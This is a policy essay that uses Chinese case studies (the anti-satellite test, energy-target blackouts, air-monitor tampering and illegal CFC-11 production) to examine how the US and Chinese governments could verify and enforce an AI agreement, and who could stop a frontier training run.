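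It is less likely that the military acted without permission. An argument published in SpaceNews rests on a government white paper that left out China's usual support for arms control in space. The military and the Foreign Ministry both help write such papers, and such a change needs high-level approval. A speaker quoted in The Space Review guessed that leaders had argued about the weapon years earlier, and that the January test might have appeared "on page 47" of a Politburo agenda because foreign governments had not reacted to previous tests. Lin Chong-Pin, a former deputy defence minister of Taiwan, speculated in Minnick's article that after two failures in 2006 the commander did not dare tell Hu the next attempt would succeed, so nobody prepared the diplomats.

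The 12-day silence after the test is evidence that it was not meant as a warning to the United States. A warning works only if the other side understands it, so leaders who intended one would probably have prepared an explanation. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment, the analyst Gregory Kulacki argues that officials' lack of preparation fits a programme driven by engineers who wanted to improve China's technology. He reports that many people in China came to regard the test as a mistake. The most likely explanation is that leaders approved the programme, but few people knew its schedule, and those who did had not thought enough about the foreign reaction.

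### A fighter flies during a visit

Exactly four years later, China's new J-20 stealth fighter made its first test flight while the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. When Gates raised it with Hu that afternoon, a senior American official thought it clear that neither Hu nor the other civilians in the room knew about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011). Hu then confirmed the flight and said it was planned in advance and unrelated to the visit. Gates later spoke of a "disconnect" between civilian and military leaders, citing the 2007 test and a 2009 confrontation at sea as earlier examples. The Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011) reported that he remained confident of Hu's control over the military.

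RANE's *A Chinese Flight Test and U.S. Demands* (2011) finds it hard to believe that Hu did not know about the test. NDTV's *Test of stealth fighter clouds US-China meet* reports that photographs of the plane had been on Chinese military websites for a few hours before the meeting. RANE's *China's Military Comes Into Its Own* (2011) points out that security officials monitor such sites and chose not to shut them down, and infers that Beijing wanted attention.

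Neither side has strong evidence. The claim that Hu didn't know rests on American visitors' impressions of his reaction. The lack of censorship shows that officials accepted the publicity, but not that Hu chose the date. Some officers may have timed the flight to impress Gates without telling Hu, in which case the flight was both a deliberate signal and a failure of coordination.

Erickson (2011) notes that the 2007 anti-satellite test, a 2010 missile defence test and the J-20's flight all took place on 11 January. If the military favoured that date for its own reasons, Hu may have been right that the flight had nothing to do with Gates. But the clash with the visit would then have been easy to foresee, and someone should have warned Hu.

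Coordination therefore explains 2007 better than signalling does, while the evidence for 2011 fits either. In both years, the Americans were talking to people who seemed to know less than the armed forces did. Gates proposed a dialogue on nuclear, missile defence, space and cyber issues, which he thought could also help to close the gap between Chinese civilians and officers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gates*. If an American official had called the Foreign Ministry on 12 January 2007 to ask what had happened to the satellite, the person who answered probably would not have known. A channel for AI incidents could have the same weakness if only diplomats answered it.

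## How do Chinese provinces and firms carry out central policy?

Beijing struggled to control even the few state companies that exported arms. Most domestic policy depends on far more people, from provincial governors to the owners of small factories. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied government decisions about oil, coal and the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among bodies that had to bargain with one another. This view of Chinese politics became known as fragmented authoritarianism.

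Much of the bargaining arises because a Chinese government body cannot give binding orders to another body of the same rank. A ministry ranks equally with a province, so the environment minister cannot command the governor of Shandong. If they disagree, they must bargain or take the dispute to a shared superior, who has little time for it. A county's environmental bureau answers to both the environmental office above it and the county government. For decades the county paid the bureau's staff, so an inspector who closed a large local factory was acting against the government that paid him.

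County leaders also consider their careers. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their economies grew faster. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) disputed this, finding that political connections mattered and growth did not. Even if growth doesn't help a county leader's career, it brings the county jobs and tax revenue, so the leader has a reason to protect local factories.

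Higher levels of government try to correct this by giving local leaders a long list of targets. Missing one of the few most important targets can cancel the credit for everything else. Local leaders therefore work hardest on those few, and may meet the rest only on paper or in a rush before the deadline.

Andrew Mertha updated the theory in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He argued that journalists, campaign groups and officials from marginal agencies had learned to exploit divisions within the state and could sometimes change a policy.

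### Meeting a target by switching off the power

In its plan for 2006 to 2010, the Chinese government promised to cut energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 20 per cent. It divided this target among the provinces, which passed their shares down to cities and counties. By the end of 2009, official figures showed a fall of 15.6 per cent. Meeting the target required a further cut of about 5 per cent in 2010, but energy intensity rose slightly in the first half of that year.

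Some local officials cut off the electricity because it was too late to install better machinery. Suppose a county's steelworks uses 60 units of energy to produce 20 units of output, while the rest of the county uses 40 to produce 80. If the steelworks closes for the last three months of the year, the county's energy use falls from 100 to 85 and its output from 100 to 95. Energy intensity falls by about 10 per cent, but the gain disappears when the steelworks reopens in January. Cutting off homes lowers energy intensity even more effectively, because households use energy but add little to measured output.

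Officials in Anping, a county in Hebei province, cut power to homes, a hospital and traffic lights. Elsewhere, factories kept running on diesel generators, which contributed to a fuel shortage that autumn. The official national result was a fall of 19.1 per cent, most of which came before the blackouts, so the policy had achieved something. But a foreign government that saw only the final figure could not have told which part of the fall would last.

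### Cotton in the air monitors

Local governments could also change the measurements. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent after China introduced automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to the central government. The air had not become dirtier, so local governments must have been understating the pollution.

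In September 2013, after months of severe smog, the central government ordered the region around Beijing to cut fine particles by 25 per cent by 2017. Some local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, a court convicted 16 people of interfering with six monitoring stations about 100 times.

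From the end of 2015, the central government sent out inspection teams that bypassed local governments. Officials of ministerial rank led the teams, so governors could not treat them as subordinates. The teams also took complaints directly from the public. Within two years they had visited every mainland province, and about 18,000 officials had faced punishment as a result. By 2017, fine particles in the Beijing region had fallen by nearly 40 per cent. The American embassy's monitor in Beijing also recorded a large fall, so local tampering with the data cannot explain the result.

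But the campaign was crude. In the winter of 2017, officials in Hebei removed coal stoves before the gas supply was ready, leaving some homes and schools without heat. *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (van der Kamp, 2021) explains this style of enforcement. A leader who distrusts local officials may prefer to order factories closed, because it is much easier to check that a factory has closed than to check that officials make a working factory run its filters every day.

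### A banned gas comes back

Unlike smog, CFC-11 is invisible. Manufacturers once used this gas to make insulating foam, but it destroys the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required all countries to stop making it by 2010. China announced in July 2007 that it had already stopped making CFCs (Feng, *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*).

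Scientists discovered new emissions of CFC-11 by measuring how slowly the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average before it breaks down. For example, if the atmosphere held 5.75 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes would break down each year. If the total fell by only 46,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the world emitted about 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016. Annual emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

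This estimate depends on how much gas breaks down each year. In the illustration, if unusual winds carried less CFC-11 upwards and only 93,500 tonnes broke down, the apparent rise would be half as large. Montzka and colleagues tested this with models of the atmosphere and concluded that they might have overstated the rise by as much as half, but that winds could not explain all of it. Two other findings also suggested that part of the rise was real. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which suggested a northern source. After 2012, autumn air samples in Hawaii that were rich in CFC-11 were also rich in industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

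Old foam also leaks CFC-11, but leaks could account for the emissions only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues thought that improbable, so someone was probably making the gas again.

### Tracing the gas to two provinces

Hawaii is too far from Asia to show which country the gas came from. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist, told Eos that "the further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes". *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) therefore used two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Each records a brief peak when polluted air blows past, and the researchers could use weather data to trace where that air had been.

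The largest changes were in Shandong and Hebei in all four models used. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year (plus or minus about 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019).

The method could not identify a city, let alone a factory. It also could not show where the rest of the gas came from, because few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa or South America. Yao Bo, a researcher at China's meteorological agency, argued that there were too few stations for a reliable estimate and that the researchers' figure could be off by nearly half. The researchers had published a similar uncertainty themselves, and even the low end of their range leaves 4,000 tonnes a year unexplained.

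### Why foam makers broke the ban

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that this was common practice across the industry. EIA did not choose the companies at random, so the proportion is a poor estimate for the whole industry, but the 18 companies were spread over ten provinces.

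Their motive was mostly money. The New York Times' *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China* quotes Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory in the Shandong town of Xingfu: "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent." He said nobody had told him until 2017 that it damaged the atmosphere. One company put the saving at 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne, while fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. A factory that used 100 tonnes a year would save 100,000 yuan. A 5,000 yuan fine every year would not deter it, and a 1 million yuan fine would deter it only if inspectors caught it more than once in ten years.

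Beijing's other policies increased the temptation to use CFC-11 illegally. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports the EIA's explanation. In 2012 the government tightened fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings, and in 2013 it began to phase out HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute for CFC-11, which also harms the ozone layer. Better insulation requires more foam, so demand for foaming agents grew while the legal supply shrank. The central government's effective enforcement of these two policies undermined its ban on CFC-11.

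### Who in China knew?

Officials in Shandong knew about illegal CFC-11 production for years before scientists announced in 2018 that emissions were rising. In 2012 they shut a plant that had made about 1,100 tonnes of the gas in 11 months. In 2016 a Shandong environment office reported that illegal production was "quite vigorous", and in 2017 a provincial official, Shao Changying, wrote in a trade journal that the foam industry was still using a large volume of CFC-11.

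Some local officials helped the factories. One company's representative told the EIA that when the city's environmental bureau planned an inspection, local officers phoned to tell him to shut down. Shao's office seems to have tried to stop the trade, but she wrote that evidence was hard to get and that few suspects received the punishment they deserved.

A national group with members from 17 ministries and agencies oversaw China's obligations to protect the ozone layer. Yang gives two reasons why it missed the breach. Its quotas and inspections concentrated on about 50 licensed chemical producers, while the foam industry was made up of many small firms. Suppliers also mixed the CFC-11 into a liquid that had to be tested chemically. Inspectors had neither the equipment nor a procedure for this, because nobody expected the gas to return.

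The explanation for this breach therefore differs across parts of the Chinese state. There is no sign that national leaders ordered it, and they had nothing to gain from it and probably did not see it. Some local officers tolerated it, and Shao's office seems to have lacked the capacity to stop it. A foreign government that treated China as a single actor could have quoted Shao's article as proof that "China knew", even though the ministry that represented China abroad may never have read the article.

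### The crackdown

China first responded in public at a meeting of the treaty's members in July 2018, where its delegation condemned the EIA's "baseless accusations". But the environment ministry had already begun checking the companies the EIA had named, and in August it announced inspections of the whole foam industry. Reuters (2018) reported that the ministry's plan also asked local authorities to carry out "self-checks". These relied on some of the same officials who had been warning factories. In November the delegation told the members that China's system for monitoring such chemicals was "extremely weak".

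Between August and October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of ten. They also found two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas, according to Yang (Caixin gives 129.9). A second national campaign followed in the summer of 2019. That September, the ministry clarified that its penalties for unlicensed production covered chemicals China had already phased out.

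*Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, reports that emissions then fell sharply.

**CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year)**

| | 2008–12 | 2014–17 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes a year, which makes it harder to believe the ministry's account of how small the problem had been. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that in May 2019 a centre within the ministry called significant use of CFC-11 in China "impossible". Ten foam companies could hardly have been responsible for a fall that large, so the inspections probably deterred many more users than they caught.

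Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, raised a better objection. Foam releases its gas slowly, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean foam makers were using much more. Caixin estimated that use at about 70,000 tonnes a year, more than the whole annual quota for the legal substitute, and Hu asked who could be using so much. At that rate, foam makers would have used 280,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2017. But NOAA later estimated that by 2019, products in eastern China held only about 75,000 tonnes more than before 2013. Illegal use may therefore have been large enough to explain the emissions without dominating the market.

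It is less clear how much of the fall resulted from the international exposure. Emissions of two related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so the decline may have begun before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. Shandong had been closing illegal plants since at least 2013, and in January 2018 Beijing tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11. Foreign pressure probably sped up and widened a crackdown that some Chinese officials already wanted. That would fit Mertha's version of the theory, in which outsiders gain influence by finding allies inside the state.

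The breach did little lasting damage to the ozone layer, largely because emissions fell again soon after it was exposed. But it had already lasted about five years, and it was discovered only because the gas drifted past foreign instruments. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the leading country has at most 12 months to respond to a breakout.

### Has Xi Jinping made the theory out of date?

Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote long before Xi became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012. Xi has since moved many decisions from ministries to party commissions, several of which he chairs, and has punished officials on a scale unseen for decades. In 2016 the government began to transfer control of environmental monitoring from cities and counties to the provinces, which weakened the local governments that had paid for it. The economist Chenggang Xu argues in *Institutional Genes* (2025) that China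 is returning from a loose authoritarian system, in which regions had considerable freedom, to a totalitarian one that regional governments administer for the centre.

The pollution inspections are good evidence that the central government has become stronger. In the 1980s, a ministry would have had to bargain with Hebei over closing its steelworks. Under Xi, a central team had the authority to end the careers of officials who refused.

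The CFC-11 case is evidence on the other side. *CFC-11*, a report by UNEP, the UN body that administers the treaty, estimates that undisclosed production worldwide rose from between 10,000 and 40,000 tonnes a year in 2007 to 2012 to between 40,000 and 70,000 in 2013 to 2018. If eastern China's output followed this pattern, as its emissions suggest, illegal production there grew during Xi's first years in power. Energy intensity also rose in nine provinces in the first half of 2021, and that autumn some local governments again cut power to factories to meet their targets, although a coal shortage was the main cause of the blackouts.

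Unlike these problems, a dispute over illegal villas in the Qinling mountains, in Shaanxi province, had Xi's personal attention from the start. According to a documentary that state television broadcast in 2019, Xi first ordered local officials in May 2014 to deal with the villas. They reported finding 202. He issued five more instructions over the next four years. A central team arrived in July 2018 and counted nearly 1,200 villas, almost all of which were then demolished. The party made the film to warn other officials, so the film may exaggerate the defiance, but the party had little reason to invent four years of subordinates evading its leader's orders.

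Tighter discipline can also make it harder for the centre to learn what is happening. An official who expects to lose his job over a bad reading has more reason to tamper with the monitor. Beijing can respond with automatic instruments and surprise visits, but it first has to know what to measure. Yang notes that China was again a main suspect after scientists detected unexpected emissions of another gas, HFC-23, from 2022. Without a good monitoring network of its own, China would find it hard to learn whether it was the source, or to prove that it wasn't.

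The theory therefore needs revising more than replacing. Xi can win almost any dispute he takes up, which was less true of the leaders Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied. But he cannot take up thousands of disputes at once, and local officials can still bargain, delay and conceal in the ones he leaves alone.

### Which orders are obeyed?

The ban on CFC-11 allows an unusually fair comparison because the same ministry enforced the same treaty on two industries over the same years. The ministry closely monitored about 50 licensed chemical producers, and Yang finds no sign that they resumed making CFCs on a large scale. Inspectors found three production sites in 2018 and 2019, all of them small and underground. The ministry seldom tested foam makers, and CFC-11 use spread among them in at least ten provinces.

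| Task | Who had to act | How Beijing could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop licensed plants from making CFCs | About 50 companies | Quotas and frequent inspections | No known large-scale return |
| Keep CFC-11 out of foam | Numerous small firms | Chemical tests, rarely done before 2018 | Years of breaches, then a sharp fall |
| Cut energy intensity by 20 per cent | Every province and its factories | Official statistics | 19.1 per cent, with some blackouts |
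| Clean the air around Beijing | Local governments and heavy industry | Automatic monitors and central teams | A large fall, despite tampering |

The central government enforces a task well when few people have to act, when it can see the results itself, and when leaders rank the task highly enough for failure to end an official's career. It enforces poorly when the work is spread among many small firms, local officials supply the evidence, or no senior leader is paying attention. Giving a task high priority can make up for the number of people who have to act, as it did with air pollution, but the enforcement is often blunt and may not last.

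Leaders can raise a task's priority quickly, but building the means to check that it is done takes longer. CFC-11 went from a neglected chemical to the subject of a national campaign within three months of the scientists' announcement. China did not publish a national technical standard for detecting such gases in industrial chemicals until 2021.

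## Who would have to carry out an AI agreement in the United States and China?

To carry out an AI agreement, a government needs the expertise to tell what a model can do and the authority to order a company to stop. In both the United States and China, the bodies with the expertise mostly lack the authority, and vice versa. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned talks between the two countries, calls this the expertise-authority gap.

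The briefing divides the work into five functions. No single body in either country performs all five.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Security review | National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Cyber Director | Cyberspace Administration, ministries of public security and state security |
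| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | Planning commission, ministries of industry and science |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign Ministry, Commerce Ministry |
| Final authority | The president, within limits set by Congress and the courts | Xi and the party's top leadership |

The armed forces belong in several of these rows, because they use AI, study the rival's progress and can object to limits.

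### Testers without power

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's newest agreements cover tests before release. But the companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release.

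CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. By November CAISI still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting to the White House. Reporting to the White House may bring the testers closer to people with power, but it also gives Chinese officials more reason to suspect that politics shaped CAISI's results.

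The Energy Department is a partial exception to the gap. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The testers have both the technical knowledge and the security clearances, but only for this kind of danger.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Asia Society describes security agencies leading this work in coordination with CAISI, but Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, does not mention CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in the general design. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign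 communications and protects government secrets, decides which models the process covers and is not required to consult anyone from Commerce on that decision. CAISI's formal role is therefore smaller than Asia Society's briefing implies. The briefing's claim that no American institution is clearly in charge of model evaluation is too strong for hacking, where the NSA now has the final say. The claim still holds for biological weapons and loss of control, which the order's test does not cover.

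Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before they share a covered model with other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This resembles the earlier bargaining over test days, but the Americans were still bargaining only with one another. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise the government to require a licence for developing or releasing them.

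The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chinese diplomats negotiating a testing agreement would now face the same difficulty in Washington that American diplomats faced in the 1990s, when they had to deal with Chinese export rules they could not read.

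### Two models go offline

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models.

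The administration acted because someone had shown that a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, made Fable 5 help with hacking. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the flaw serious and said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. War on the Rocks blamed the lack of a trusted, standardised way to evaluate such claims. Commerce could switch off a model faster than anyone could settle whether it was dangerous, which is a practical example of the expertise-authority gap.

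Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a key official (Insurance Journal, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Mythos 5 returned to about 100 vetted American institutions. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that the government presented its evidence orally and published no standard for what triggered or ended the shutdown.

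The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the department's letter covered foreigners from all countries. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

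### The Pentagon, the courts and the states

The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

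The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's case. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A company could similarly go to court to challenge a president's order to comply with a treaty.

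The Shenzhen understanding is that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. The department that would have to apply this limit has spent most of the year resisting a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons. But it may have objected only to a company setting the rules, so the dispute is weak evidence that officers would ignore a rule from the president.

The quarrel may be hard to see from Beijing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Asia Society suspects that close cooperation between American laboratories and the government strengthens this impression. A Chinese analyst with this view would assume that the US government had chosen to break an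 agreement if an American company breached it.

Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes govern the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A House attempt to suspend state AI laws for ten years failed in the Senate, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against them instead. National Law Review expects the order to run into constitutional problems, partly because the federal government cannot conscript state officials. For an agreement with China, the states matter most as sources of information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, so a federal official whom China contacts about an incident may know less about it than California officials do.

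### A pledge without penalties

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
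2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

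For an international agreement, the accord's main weakness is that the auditors report to the company's board, so the US government could not use their findings to reassure China unless the company chose to share them. The signatories also differ from CAISI's partners. Microsoft had a testing agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and NVIDIA signed it but are not among the testing partners that Asia Society names. Still, the accord gives companies a reason to build audit teams that a later law or treaty could use, and its text leaves room for such a law.

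In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in methods that protect data. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They may have agreed to more in private, so the statement does not prove that they refused. But a foreign government could not have told from the public record whether the research had stopped.

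### Many owners in Beijing

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has real power over companies, which must register generative AI services with it and pass a security assessment. But the CAC's main job is controlling information, and its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Skill at finding banned political content does not necessarily help an office identify a model that could help someone make a virus.

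Several other Chinese bodies have relevant responsibilities. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, directs investment in computing centres. The industry ministry writes technical standards, and the science ministry funds research. The Ministry of Public Security polices networks, and the Ministry of State Security handles espionage. The armed forces have their own science and technology commission, with teams in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen that look for commercial inventions with military uses. Asia Society reports that these teams seem to have kept working through the recent military purges.

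The Foreign Ministry would probably be the most visible of these bodies in talks but among the weakest at home. It lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the others, and relies on outside experts such as those at Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University. American negotiators might be talking to people who do not know what the armed forces are doing, as with the anti-satellite test of 2007.

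Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design" and says that Xi has balanced the AI portfolio among senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, has influence over the cyberspace and security agencies. Ding Xuexiang oversees planning and science, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng oversees trade talks with the United States. This arrangement keeps any one of them from controlling what Xi hears about AI, but it also means only Xi can settle a serious dispute among them.

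The technical experts are outside this chain of command. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025, links universities, laboratories and government-affiliated research centres. It is a network rather than an agency, and it tests no models itself, though several members do. None of its experts has formal authority to negotiate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay by an American undergraduate, treats CnAISDA as CAISI's counterpart, but Asia Society's more detailed account makes that comparison doubtful. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American export blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI.

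The two countries' testers share some vocabulary. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework grades risks and covers hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. That is broader than the American order, which tests for hacking abilities. But the framework doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, and Chinese testers do not appear to work as closely with their country's laboratories as CAISI does with American ones.

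### Local subsidies, foreign chips and company data

China's provinces and cities finance computing centres and subsidise computing for local companies, hoping that one will become the next DeepSeek. A national pause would leave some of these governments with idle buildings and debts. The NDRC, which might have to enforce a pause, appears to staff some of its AI task forces with people from local planning commissions. Environmental inspectors had similar local ties because county governments paid them, although officials on loan to Beijing may be more independent of their home cities.

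Chinese companies also want things that the central government doesn't. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an AI chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. They wanted computing power, while the government wanted customers for Chinese chips. A unitary actor model would leave out this conflict, but the government did get companies to stop. Large orders from one foreign supplier are easy to see, so the case is weaker evidence that the government could stop companies from using smuggled chips or renting computing power abroad.

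The state has had less success with data. The National Data Administration, set up under the NDRC in 2023, is supposed to open up the data that large technology companies hold. According to Asia Society, the agency's early attempts to list that data reportedly met resistance. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would also need companies to reveal what they had, and might meet the same resistance.

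### Could either leader stop a training run within a month?

Suppose each leader learned today of a training run that broke an agreement and sincerely wanted to stop the run. A month is a demanding but reasonable deadline for stopping it. In Gan's agreement game, cooperation ends about four months sooner for each month of delay in responding to a breach.

An American president has several legal tools, but nobody designed any of them for this. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from 2024, considered whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, and its short answer was no. A single emergency order is an easier task, and these are the likeliest means:

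| Means | How it might stop a run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Bar foreign staff from working with the model | American staff could continue |
| Defense Production Act | Direct chips elsewhere, or order the company to put other work first | Presidents have used it to speed up production, not to stop it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions with foreigners | It needs a largely foreign threat, and exempts "informational materials" |
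| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close computers as electronic devices in an emergency | No president has used it this way, and courts might reject it |
| Contracts and political pressure | Threaten the company's government business | The company may refuse or sue |

The June export letter worked within hours because Anthropic was serving foreign customers. A training run has no customers, so the same letter would remove only the foreign researchers. That might cripple some laboratories, but it would not legally require the remaining staff to stop. The Defense Production Act can also expire. Lawfare noted that Congress had most recently extended it through September 2026, so using it now depends on a later renewal.

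One part of that act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors and protects the participants from antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that laboratories could use this protection to agree on a pause or on a slower pace for larger training runs. There may be some demand for such an agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

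Informal pressure has been the most reliable tool so far. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch within two weeks. The Center for American Progress argues that reviews backed by the threat of such action are voluntary "in name only". But this example concerns a release, and a company that postpones a release keeps its model. If it stopped a training run, it would lose time against competitors and leave expensive computers idle.

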